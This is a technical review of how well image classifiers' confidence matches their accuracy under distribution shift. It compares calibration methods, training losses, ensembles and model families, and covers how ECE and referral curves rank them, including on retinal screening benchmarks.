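Fitting the temperature on texture photographs as well as clean images can reduce overconfidence under a natural shift, but it can also make the network underconfident on clean images. Suppose a two-class network always scores its predicted class 4 points above the other and is right on 95% of clean images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images sets T to 1.36, which makes the confidence 0.95. If the fitting set also includes one texture photograph for every ten clean images, the network is just as confident on the textures, but their labels give each class a probability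 of one half. The best T then rises to 1.74 and the confidence falls to 0.91. If a new camera lowers accuracy to 85%, the network is overconfident by 6 percentage points instead of 10, but on clean images it is now underconfident by 4.

Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off in ECE on Living17, Entity30, Camelyon17, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The calibrators with textures had much lower errors on shifted images but sometimes substantially higher errors on in-distribution ones. A clinic whose scanner rarely changes may therefore be better off calibrating without textures. A user who expects a shift but has no labelled images from the new setting can get most of the available benefit from a few hundred or a few thousand texture photographs and a one-parameter calibrator.

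### Corrupted images as fitting data

Textures are one way to prepare a calibrator for harder images. An earlier way was to fit it on corrupted ones. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) added Gaussian noise to the validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps from its normal level to random guessing. They then fitted ordinary calibrators on the noisy images. They argued that a real shift is the sum of many small changes, which together behave roughly like Gaussian noise.

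They tested the ImageNet networks on Hendrycks and Dietterich's 19 corruption types, some of which are themselves kinds of noise. The table gives the average ECE.

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted on clean images | Temperature fitted on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
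| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 |

Fitting calibrators on noisy images helped five of the seven networks, made no real difference to ResNet-50 and doubled the error of VGG19. More flexible calibrators gained more. For every network, the best calibrator fitted on noisy images beat the best one fitted on clean images, but the best calibrator varied from network to network, so a user would need labelled images from the new setting to know which one to choose.

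The evidence from natural images is limited to ObjectNet. The paper's plot shows that confidence matched accuracy only when the calibrator was fitted on noise, while the other calibrators remained overconfident. In one example, a network mistook a doormat photographed from an unusual viewpoint for a handkerchief, with a confidence of 0.91. Ordinary recalibration lowered this to 0.85, and fitting on noise lowered it to 0.45.

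A calibrator fitted on images that range from clean to unrecognisable will probably lower confidence too much when the shift is mild or absent. Kim and Kwon report that such a calibrator left networks worse calibrated on clean images than no correction. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that this method can work only to the extent that the artificial changes resemble the real ones, but they did not include it in their comparison. Their results with textures suggest that the fitting images need not resemble the shift at all, at least when the aim is only to lower confidence by a moderate amount.

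Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, treated ImageNet-C as 76 domains, one for each combination of corruption type and strength plus one for the clean images, and fitted a single temperature on all of them together. This temperature was unreliable even on test images from one of those domains, such as Gaussian noise at strength 5. A single temperature has to compromise between mild and severe corruptions, so it can be too high for one domain and too low for another. Yu and colleagues instead propose learning a rule that predicts a temperature for each domain. This requires labelled images from several domains that together represent the shifts the model will face, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider highly impractical.

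### Training losses

Researchers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the standard cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the training labels, with four alternatives:

- Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over all classes. With the setting used here (0.05), the target in a 17-class task is 0.953 for the true class and 0.003 for each of the others.
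- Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for predictions that concentrate on few classes.
- Focal loss multiplies the loss on each image by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.9, so the network gains little from becoming even more confident on images it already classifies well.
- The combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation.

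They used the same settings for every task, choosing those with the best average calibration on in-distribution data, since a user would not have the shifted images to tune on.

Without post-hoc correction, the combined loss did best of the five losses on shifted images. For networks trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of the standard loss. Neither component did as well consistently on its own, and accuracy was similar for all five losses. The combined loss was not significantly different from post-hoc calibration with textures, so it is a reasonable choice for avoiding a separate calibration step.

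After post-hoc calibration, no loss was consistently better than the standard one, so someone who plans to recalibrate can train the network in the usual way. The combined loss also has a drawback similar to that of the textures, since it often raised calibration error on in-distribution images.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

The researchers also built ensembles from random groups of three trained networks. Whichever calibrator they used, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members. This agrees with the results of Seligmann and colleagues on WILDS, and extends them to medical images and to networks fine-tuned from foundation models.

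A user can fit a temperature for each ensemble member and then average the probabilities, or average first and fit a single temperature. Calibrating the members first gave a lower ECE on shifted images in every task. Calibrating the average was better on in-distribution images for Living17, Entity30, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and mammograms.

Suppose three calibrated members are each right on 90% of clean images, with an average confidence of 0.90. Because they sometimes disagree, the average of their predictions might be right on 92% with a confidence of only 0.87. A temperature fitted to the averaged predictions would raise their confidence to 0.92, which matches their accuracy on clean images. The same temperature would also raise confidence on shifted images, where accuracy is lower. If the ensemble is left slightly underconfident on clean images, its accuracy can fall somewhat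 before it becomes overconfident.

Texture images helped single networks on all eight tasks but often made ensembles' calibration worse. They raised ECE on shifted images for retinal photographs, mammograms and Camelyon17, and harmed in-distribution calibration even more. Averaging already lowers confidence, so also raising every member's temperature probably lowers it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting an ordinary temperature for each member on clean images and then averaging. The best results overall came from doing this with fine-tuned foundation models.

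Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, used the same order of steps for a different reason. They wanted to improve accuracy by averaging the outputs of a standard network and a "robust" one, trained to ignore features that predict the class only in the training data. The standard network is usually more accurate on in-distribution images, and the robust one on shifted images.

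Averaging the two networks' probabilities can fail if one network is more overconfident than the other. Suppose the standard network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, while the robust one gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.10. The average for "cat" is 0.545, so the ensemble answers "cat". If the standard network is right only 80% of the time at that confidence, calibration lowers its 0.99 to 0.80, the average for "cat" falls to 0.45, and the ensemble answers "dog". Kumar and colleagues therefore choose a temperature for each network that makes its average confidence on in-distribution images equal to its accuracy on them.

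Across 11 natural shifts, the calibrated ensemble was right on 74.5% of images, compared with 72.3% for the robust network and 65.2% for the standard one. It was also the most accurate on in-distribution images, at 90.3%. These results show that calibrating first helps accuracy under shift, but they don't show that it makes the confidence reliable, because the ensemble's members were still badly calibrated on the shifted images.

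The ranking was different on three artificial shifts, which researchers had built so that a misleading feature points to the wrong class in the test data. On these, the ensemble was more accurate than the standard network but less accurate than the robust one. Kumar and colleagues explain that in many natural shifts the misleading feature is only weaker or missing. For example, a network trained on sloth bears may look for a shaggy mane, which polar bears do not have. The standard network then contributes little information about the class, and the robust one can still decide the answer. If the feature points to the wrong class, the standard network pulls the average towards the wrong answer. Comparing the methods only on the artificial shifts would have favoured the robust network, although the ensemble did better on average on the natural ones.

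## Comparing families of vision models

Most of the comparisons so far were between ways of correcting or averaging a given network's predictions. A user can also choose a different network, and there is better evidence that conclusions about that choice drawn from corrupted images hold on natural ones. Most of this evidence comes from Minderer and colleagues, who measured the accuracy and calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet-C and on the natural sets ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Later studies of newer networks and other tasks support some of their conclusions and contradict others.

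### The 180 networks

A family is a group of networks that share a design and a training method but differ in size. These were among the main ones:

- ViT (vision transformer) cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other with a transformer, a design that came from language processing.
- MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses only plain fully connected layers.
- BiT consists of ResNets, which are convolutional networks, pre-trained on large collections of labelled images.
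- ResNeXt-WSL consists of convolutional networks that first learned to predict the hashtags of billions of social media pictures.
- SimCLR consists of ResNets that first learned from images without labels.
- CLIP learned from pairs of images and texts, and classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes.

Every network except CLIP finished its training on ImageNet. The researchers fitted a temperature for each network on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs and measured ECE on the other 40,000, with and without the temperature. Temperature scaling removes differences in overall overconfidence or underconfidence, which makes the remaining differences easier to see.

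On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViT was better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy after temperature scaling. The amount of pre-training data did not explain such differences. The smallest BiT network had an ECE of about 0.018 whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million, 13 million or 300 million images. Within a family, larger networks tended to have a slightly higher ECE.

On ImageNet-C, both classification error and ECE generally rose with corruption strength, but ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. The effect of model size also reversed at high strengths, where the larger members of most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

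The results on the three natural sets were largely consistent with those on ImageNet. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network beats it on both accuracy and calibration. The networks that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet, mainly the largest ViT and MLP-Mixer models, remained so on the natural sets. More accurate networks also tended to be better calibrated on those sets.

This is good evidence that the ranking of these families carries over, but the evidence depends partly on accuracy. The most accurate network in a comparison is Pareto-optimal by definition, so a network that is the most accurate in every comparison stays Pareto-optimal even if its ECE becomes the worst of all.

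The size of the error carried over less well. Minderer and colleagues found that for some families ECE closely follows a curve of the form

ECE = a × (classification error)ᵏ

They fitted a and k separately for the corrupted sets and for the other four sets (ImageNet and the three natural ones), after temperature scaling. At a classification error of 40%, the fitted curves for ViT give an ECE of about 0.04 on corrupted images and about 0.075 on the other sets. For BiT the figures are closer, at about 0.07 and 0.08. The second curve is fitted to only four sets, one of which is the specially selected ImageNet-A, so its uncertainty is large. Still, estimating a ViT's calibration error from corruptions of equal difficulty could understate it by a factor of two.

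### Ranking networks and ranking methods

The 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues seems to contradict these results. They found that good calibration on in-distribution data usually did not predict good calibration on shifted data, whereas Minderer and colleagues found that it did.

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven ways of getting probabilities from one network design per dataset, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. Temperature scaling can make almost any network look well calibrated on clean photographs, so good calibration there is weak evidence of how its confidence will change when the images change. Differences that remain after every network has had the same correction are more likely to come from what the networks have learned, and these differences can persist on new images.

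The 180 networks also range from AlexNet, published in 2012, to transformers with over 600 million parameters. A stable order is easier to find among very different networks than among seven variants of a single network, so the two findings are compatible. Tests on clean images are more useful for choosing a network than for choosing a calibration method.

### Networks that are underconfident to begin with

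The Noisy Student EfficientNets did not follow the usual trend in the 2021 comparison. Before temperature scaling, their ECE fell as the corruptions got stronger. They were underconfident on ImageNet, and shift usually makes a network more confident relative to its accuracy, which cancelled part of that underconfidence. After temperature scaling, their ECE rose with corruption strength, as it did for all the other networks.

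Minderer and colleagues suspect that label smoothing made the EfficientNet models underconfident, because EfficientNet was the only family they considered that had trained with it. To test this, they trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on the corruption strength. After temperature scaling, the network without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength. They conclude that an underconfident network is well calibrated only for a particular amount of shift, and that its calibration will be worse when the shift is mild or absent.

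In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT and the Swin transformer). The newer networks were more accurate on ImageNet but underconfident. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT.

As corruptions got stronger, ECE rose for the older networks, which were overconfident, and fell for the newer ones, which were underconfident. A similar split appeared on natural images. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, it rose sharply for the older networks and stayed about the same for the newer ones. The design of ImageNet-A puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, but the split also appeared on ImageNet-V2.

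Temperature scaling can make a network's calibration worse on harder photographs. Suppose a network is right on 86% of ordinary photographs with an average confidence of 77%, and on 70% of harder ones with an average confidence of 68%. It is underconfident by 9 points on the ordinary photographs and by 2 on the harder ones. If temperature scaling raises its confidence on ordinary photographs to 86%, its confidence on the harder ones might rise to 78%, making it overconfident there by 8 points.

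Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling can worsen calibration under both synthetic corruptions and natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at strength 4 and by 0.034 at strength 5. Among the natural shifts, it worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 and ViT became better calibrated on both sets. Someone whose network is underconfident on clean images and who expects a strong shift may do better without temperature scaling.

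The calibration ranking of the networks did not hold on medical images. After fine-tuning on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, the convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet) were better calibrated than the transformers on all four tasks, even without shift. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the networks' behaviour on ImageNet comes from extensive pre-training on similar images, not from their design.

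### Thirteen networks on four natural sets

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested the claim that transformers are better calibrated than convolutional networks. They compared two transformer families, ViT and Swin, with two convolutional ones, BiT and ConvNeXt. The table shows the ECE of eight of the 13 networks without temperature scaling.

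| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.6% | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.112 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| ViT-L | 84.4% | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.120 | 0.107 |
| ViT-B | 78.0% | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.229 | 0.130 |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.087 |
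| Swin-B | 84.7% | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| BiT, largest | 78.2% | 0.094 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.299 | 0.315 |
| BiT, smallest | 74.0% | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.155 | 0.429 | 0.249 |

The two ViT networks have the lowest ECE on ImageNet, but Swin-L is better calibrated than both on all four natural sets. Across all 13 networks, ECE on ImageNet has a rank correlation of 0.6 with ECE on ImageNet-V2, but only 0.3 to 0.4 with ECE on the other three natural sets. The rank correlations between the natural sets are higher, at 0.7 to 0.9, partly because the six BiT networks have the highest ECE on all four.

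The finding about Pareto-optimal networks does not fully hold here either. Four of the 13 networks are Pareto-optimal on ImageNet: ConvNeXt-XL, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-L and ViT-B. Neither ViT is Pareto-optimal on any of the four natural sets. Only ConvNeXt-XL is Pareto-optimal on every set, which is guaranteed because it is the most accurate network on each one.

Underconfidence could explain much of this. Swin-B's accuracy falls by 25 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-R while its ECE falls from 0.084 to 0.022, as expected of a network that is underconfident on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling might therefore have made the ranking of models more consistent. Pinto and colleagues did not report ECE on ImageNet-C, so it is unclear from their results whether ECE on corrupted images would have predicted the ranking on the natural sets better than ECE on clean photographs did.

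The size trend is also weaker in these figures. Pinto and colleagues write that ECE typically decreases as the networks in a family get larger. It does for all four families on ImageNet-A, but on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the largest BiT and ConvNeXt networks have a higher ECE than the smallest ones.

Some of the differences between studies probably have nothing to do with network design. ConvNeXt-B has an ECE of 0.029 on ImageNet in this study and 0.094 in Hekler and colleagues' study, although both took the network from the same software library. They may have used different versions of the weights or prepared the images differently. Pinto and colleagues found that preparing the images another way lowered the smallest BiT network's ECE from 0.035 to 0.016 on ImageNet, from 0.085 to 0.018 on ImageNet-V2 and from 0.429 to 0.197 on ImageNet-A, and raised its ImageNet accuracy by six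 points.

Pinto and colleagues warn that a low ECE may not be enough for a user who wants to reject likely errors. By their measure, ViT-L was more confident on the ImageNet-R pictures it got wrong than on those it got right, despite an ECE of 0.031. These results are hard to reconcile, because if confidence is within a few points of accuracy, high-confidence predictions must be right more often than low-confidence ones unless confidence hardly varies between images. The warning therefore needs an independent check.

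### Networks fine-tuned for other tasks

The ImageNet sets all use the same classes, but Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, tested whether the advantage of larger networks also appears after fine-tuning on new tasks. They fine-tuned 100 pre-trained networks, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, on four tasks from DomainBed, a benchmark in which each dataset contains several kinds of images, or domains. They kept one domain out of training for the test, for example art in a dataset that also contains cartoons, photographs and sketches, and chose the training settings using only the other domains.

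Larger networks generally had a lower ECE on the unseen domain. On the four-domain dataset just described, each doubling of the number of parameters lowered ECE by roughly the same amount. These results support the size trend on natural shifts that are quite different from corruptions. More pre-training data also lowered ECE. This differs from the earlier result, but Minderer and colleagues measured that effect on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

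VGG networks, an old convolutional design with over 130 million parameters, did not follow the trend. Neither did MLP-Mixer, one of the two best-calibrated families in the 2021 comparison, but this may be because the two studies used different Mixer networks. Those in the 2021 study were pre-trained on at least 300 million images, while Naganuma and colleagues used versions pre-trained on about 14 million, and the larger of these was less accurate on ImageNet than the smaller one (72.1% against 76.6%). EfficientNets were also worse calibrated on the new tasks than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, possibly because an automated search had tuned their design to ImageNet.

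Roschewitz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about size. Across eight tasks, they found that calibration under shift tended to get worse as networks grew. This may be because they trained many of their networks from scratch, and a large network without pre-training may overfit a small dataset, but no experiment has tested this explanation in isolation.

Naganuma and colleagues also used Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides. Every network was over 90% accurate on the unseen hospital with an ECE near zero, so the networks barely differed on this task. The DenseNet-121 mentioned earlier reached only 70% accuracy on Camelyon17. Naganuma and colleagues' networks may have done better because they were pre-trained on ImageNet or because the held-out hospital was easier.

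None of these four comparisons includes ObjectNet, so they do not show whether ViT would keep its advantage over BiT on objects photographed from odd angles. ObjectNet would be a useful test because it varies viewpoint and background, which corruptions leave unchanged.

### How the measurement can reverse a ranking

The method used to estimate ECE can also change how networks rank. Wide bins can make the estimate too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel. Bins with few images make it too high. Their accuracy will differ from their average confidence by chance, and these gaps can't cancel across bins because ECE uses their absolute values.

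Minderer and colleagues derived the second error for the square of the gap, which is easier to analyse than its absolute value. Let A be 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if not, let C be its confidence, and let nᵢ be the number of images in bin i. On average, the measured squared gap exceeds the true one by

bias = (V[A] + V[C] − 2 Cov[C, A]) / nᵢ

V is the variance and Cov the covariance within the bin. V[A] equals p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy in the bin, so it is 0.24 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.09 at 90%. The covariance term reduces the bias if the network is more confident on the images it gets right. The bias is therefore smaller for more accurate networks, and it grows as the bins get smaller.

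The next table applies the formula to two invented networks. Each gives nearly the same confidence on every image, so V[C] and the covariance are close to zero. The last three columns show the square root of the average measured squared gap.

| Network | Accuracy | True gap | 10,000 images, 10 bins | 40,000 images, 100 bins | 10,000 images, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
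| Q | 60% | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Q is truly better calibrated than P. With 10,000 images and 100 bins, it appears to be worse.

For BiT networks that differed in size and pre-training, all tested on ImageNet after temperature scaling, plotting ECE against classification error gave points close to a straight line. The number of bins used to compute ECE determined whether that line sloped up or down, and so whether more accurate networks looked worse or better calibrated.

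This problem affects natural sets more because they are small. With 100 bins, each bin holds 100 images from ImageNet-V2, compared with 400 from each corrupted set in the 2021 study. In the table, that difference alone puts Q ahead on the larger set and P ahead on the smaller one. Readers could mistake this reversal for a real difference between corruptions and new photographs. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the same number of images and bins for both kinds of test.

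Minderer and colleagues repeated their analysis with other numbers of bins and other versions of ECE, and the set of Pareto-optimal networks rarely changed, because the networks differed so much in accuracy. Brier score and NLL gave similar results. The ranking among good networks is less certain. On ImageNet-V2, Pinto and colleagues report an ECE of 0.0291 for ConvNeXt-B and 0.0303 for Swin-L. With 10,000 images, a measured accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.004, so a difference of 0.001 in ECE is within sampling error.

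### Image-text models

CLIP works differently from the other families. One part of it turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a text such as "a photo of a lighthouse". CLIP computes the similarity s between the image and the text for each class, multiplies it by a fixed scale τ, and applies softmax:

probability of class i = exp(τsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

The scale τ acts like an inverse temperature. If the similarities for two classes are 0.26 and 0.24, the top class gets a probability of 0.88 with τ = 100 and 0.73 with τ = 50. CLIP can use any list of class names without further training, which is known as zero-shot classification.

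Minderer and colleagues included two zero-shot CLIP networks and found them well calibrated on ImageNet for their accuracy. Their fitted curves allow a rough comparison with ViT under shift. At a classification error of 40%, CLIP's ECE after temperature scaling is about 0.025 on both the corrupted images and the other sets, lower than ViT's on both. At an error of 70%, it is about 0.05 on corrupted images, slightly lower than ViT's, but about 0.17 on the other sets, slightly higher than ViT's. CLIP's advantage on corrupted images may therefore disappear on the hardest natural ones, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two CLIP networks and four sets.

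The size trend may not hold for CLIP. Naganuma and colleagues tested three zero-shot CLIP networks on the DomainBed tasks and found that ECE got worse as the image encoder grew, the reverse of the trend in most other networks they tested. They kept these results separate because web-scale training data probably contains pictures like those in the test domains. For the same reason, it is unclear whether blurred photographs or sketches are a shift for CLIP.

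Prompt tuning adapts CLIP by learning a few numbers that replace "a photo of a" in the text. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) describe zero-shot CLIP as well calibrated, but found that tuning made it underconfident on the classes it had trained on and overconfident on new ones. They tuned prompts on some of a dataset's classes, using 16 labelled images per class, and then tested on both those classes and the remaining ones. They relate the miscalibration to the gap between the two highest scores, which tuning made too small for the trained classes and too large for the new ones.

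Sharifdeen and colleagues used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as their shifted images. They did not include ImageNet-C, so their work does not show whether the tuning methods would rank the same on corrupted images. ImageNet-C also could not have revealed the problem with new classes, because it has the same classes as ImageNet. Temperature scaling fitted on the trained classes would make that problem worse, because it would raise confidence on all images, including those from the new classes.

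## Retinal screening and the Shifts challenge

ECE averages over all of a model's predictions, but a clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor also needs to know whether the model's mistakes are among its least certain predictions, where the doctor will catch them. Two benchmarks built from real data measure this. One uses photographs of the retina. The other, Shifts, covers weather, translation, traffic, brain scans and cargo ships, so most of its tasks are not image tasks. Both can test whether ensembles, which did best on corrupted images in 2019, also do best on natural shifts.

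### How a referral curve works

An error-retention curve takes four steps:

1. Record the model's uncertainty about each prediction, for example one minus its confidence.
2. Sort the predictions from most to least certain.
3. Hand the least certain prediction to a person, whose answer replaces the model's. Then hand over the next one, and so on. The benchmarks assume that the person is always right.
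4. At each stage, divide the number of remaining mistakes by the number of all cases, and plot the result against the share of predictions that the model keeps.

R-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. A referral curve orders the cases the same way but shows accuracy on those the model keeps.

The table shows ten predictions from each of two invented models, M and N. Both models get seven right. Each row adds the next most certain prediction to those that the model keeps.

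| Predictions kept | M: confidence of the last one | M: right? | M: error | N: confidence of the last one | N: right? | N: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 0 | 0.84 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 0 | 0.82 | no | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.97 | yes | 0 | 0.80 | yes | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | yes | 0 | 0.78 | yes | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | yes | 0 | 0.76 | yes | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.94 | yes | 0 | 0.64 | yes | 0.1 |
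| 7 | 0.93 | no | 0.1 | 0.62 | no | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.92 | yes | 0.1 | 0.60 | yes | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.91 | no | 0.2 | 0.58 | no | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | no | 0.3 | 0.56 | yes | 0.3 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an R-AUC of 0.055 for M and 0.135 for N. Handing over cases at random would give 0.15 on average, and the best possible order would give 0.045, so M is close to ideal and N is hardly better than chance.

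ECE ranks the two models in the opposite order. With one bin above a confidence of 0.7 and one below, N's average confidence equals its accuracy in both bins (0.80 in the upper, 0.60 in the lower), so its ECE is zero. M has an average confidence of 0.945 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its ECE is 0.245.

Which model is better depends on how the clinic decides what to refer. With the earlier penalties (1 for a referral, 8 for a mistake), a clinic that always refers the least certain half has a total penalty of 5 with M and 13 with N. A clinic that refers every case with confidence below 0.875 refers none of the ten with M, and its three mistakes give a total of 24. With N it refers all ten, for a total of 10.

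The curve depends only on the order of the predictions. In a two-class problem such as "diseased or not", temperature scaling never changes that order, so it can greatly improve ECE without improving referral.

### Small benchmarks and a medical task

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) asked whether Bayesian methods rank in the same order on a medical task as on the usual tests, the UCI datasets, which are small tables with 4 to 16 input columns. In one published ranking on these datasets, variational inference had an average rank of 7.5 and dropout 12.1, where lower is better.

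Their medical task was to detect sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained small convolutional networks on 35,126 photographs from a Kaggle competition. They then tested the networks on photographs from the same source and on a collection from India, taken of different patients with different equipment. The table gives each method's accuracy on the half of the cases for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest.

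| Method | Same source | India |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 86.1% | 77.5% |
| Variational inference | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| Dropout | 91.3% | 84.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 92.4% | 87.1% |

Dropout beat variational inference on both sets, the reverse of the UCI ranking. Filos and colleagues concluded that researchers may have tuned some methods too closely to the small datasets. However, the paper also lists UCI results from other studies, in which variational inference has the worst log-likelihood on seven of the nine datasets. Rankings therefore seem to differ among the small benchmarks as well as between them and the medical task.

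### Two shifts in retinal photographs

The larger follow-up, by Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, used a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters. Specialists had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form), and the networks had to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4. The researchers built two tests:

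- For the country shift, they trained on photographs from the United States and tested on 2,929 photographs from India.
- For the severity shift, they trained only on grades 0 to 2 and tested on 3,524 American photographs of grades 3 and 4.

The severity shift uses real photographs, but the researchers created it by choosing which ones to leave out of training. Every eye in the shifted set is diseased, so accuracy there is the share of diseased eyes that the network detects, and a network that classified every eye as diseased would score 100%.

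The researchers compared a plain network with five Bayesian methods. Two of these, dropout and variational inference, appear in the earlier comparisons. Radial variational inference samples the weights in a way that makes training less noisy. Function-space variational inference places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. The rank-1 method multiplies each layer's non-random weight matrix by a random pattern built from two short vectors, which greatly reduces the number of random values. They also built an ensemble of three networks for every method and tuned everything on in-distribution images.

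In the table, the number before each arrow is for in-distribution images and the number after it is for shifted ones. Accuracy is again measured on the half of the cases the method was most certain about.

| Method | Country: ECE | Country: accuracy | Severity: ECE | Severity: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.10 → 0.13 | 95.9% → 87.6% | 0.11 → 0.23 | 95.2% → 93.2% |
| Dropout | 0.03 → 0.09 | 97.4% → 88.1% | 0.02 → 0.06 | 97.2% → 99.5% |
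| Variational | 0.11 → 0.13 | 94.5% → 92.1% | 0.07 → 0.19 | 95.0% → 86.7% |
| Radial variational | 0.09 → 0.14 | 81.8% → 81.5% | 0.05 → 0.23 | 93.5% → 59.3% |
| Function-space | 0.05 → 0.08 | 96.4% → 90.7% | 0.06 → 0.23 | 95.6% → 88.5% |
| Rank-1 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 95.3% → 91.4% | 0.06 → 0.22 | 95.1% → 82.6% |
| Ensemble, plain | 0.06 → 0.08 | 97.2% → 92.4% | 0.06 → 0.15 | 96.3% → 89.8% |
| Ensemble, dropout | 0.02 → 0.09 | 97.8% → 88.0% | 0.01 → 0.03 | 97.8% → 99.4% |
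| Ensemble, variational | 0.06 → 0.06 | 95.4% → 93.7% | 0.02 → 0.10 | 96.1% → 87.4% |
| Ensemble, radial | 0.06 → 0.10 | 83.4% → 79.8% | 0.07 → 0.15 | 95.1% → 58.0% |
| Ensemble, function-space | 0.03 → 0.07 | 97.1% → 91.1% | 0.04 → 0.19 | 96.4% → 86.3% |
| Ensemble, rank-1 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 96.9% → 93.5% | 0.02 → 0.12 | 96.1% → 81.6% |

As on corrupted images, ECE rose under shift for every method except the variational ensemble on the country shift, where it did not change.

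The order of the methods was much less stable. Dropout and its ensemble were the two best methods at referral on in-distribution images and under the severity shift, but they came eighth and ninth out of twelve under the country shift. The variational ensemble was eighth on the American photographs and first on the Indian ones. Across the twelve methods, the rank correlation between accuracy after referral on the American photographs and on the Indian ones was only 0.2. Between the country shift and the severity shift it was 0.1. Without the two radial methods, which did badly under both shifts, it was −0.6, so the remaining methods that did better under one shift tended to do worse under the other. ECE was somewhat more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.5 between the two shifts.

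ECE and referral also rank methods differently on the same images, as with the invented models M and N. On the Indian photographs, variational inference had a higher ECE than dropout (0.13 against 0.09) but was right on 92.1% of the cases it kept, compared with 88.1% for dropout.

### Confidence that rose in the new country

The country shift looks harmless on the standard measure of diagnostic quality, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The plain network's AUC rose from 87.4% on the American photographs to 92.2% on the Indian ones. The British National Health Service's minimum for automated screening is detecting 85% of diseased eyes and correctly identifying 80% of healthy ones. Only dropout and the dropout ensemble met this minimum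 on the American photographs, but nearly every method met it on the Indian ones.

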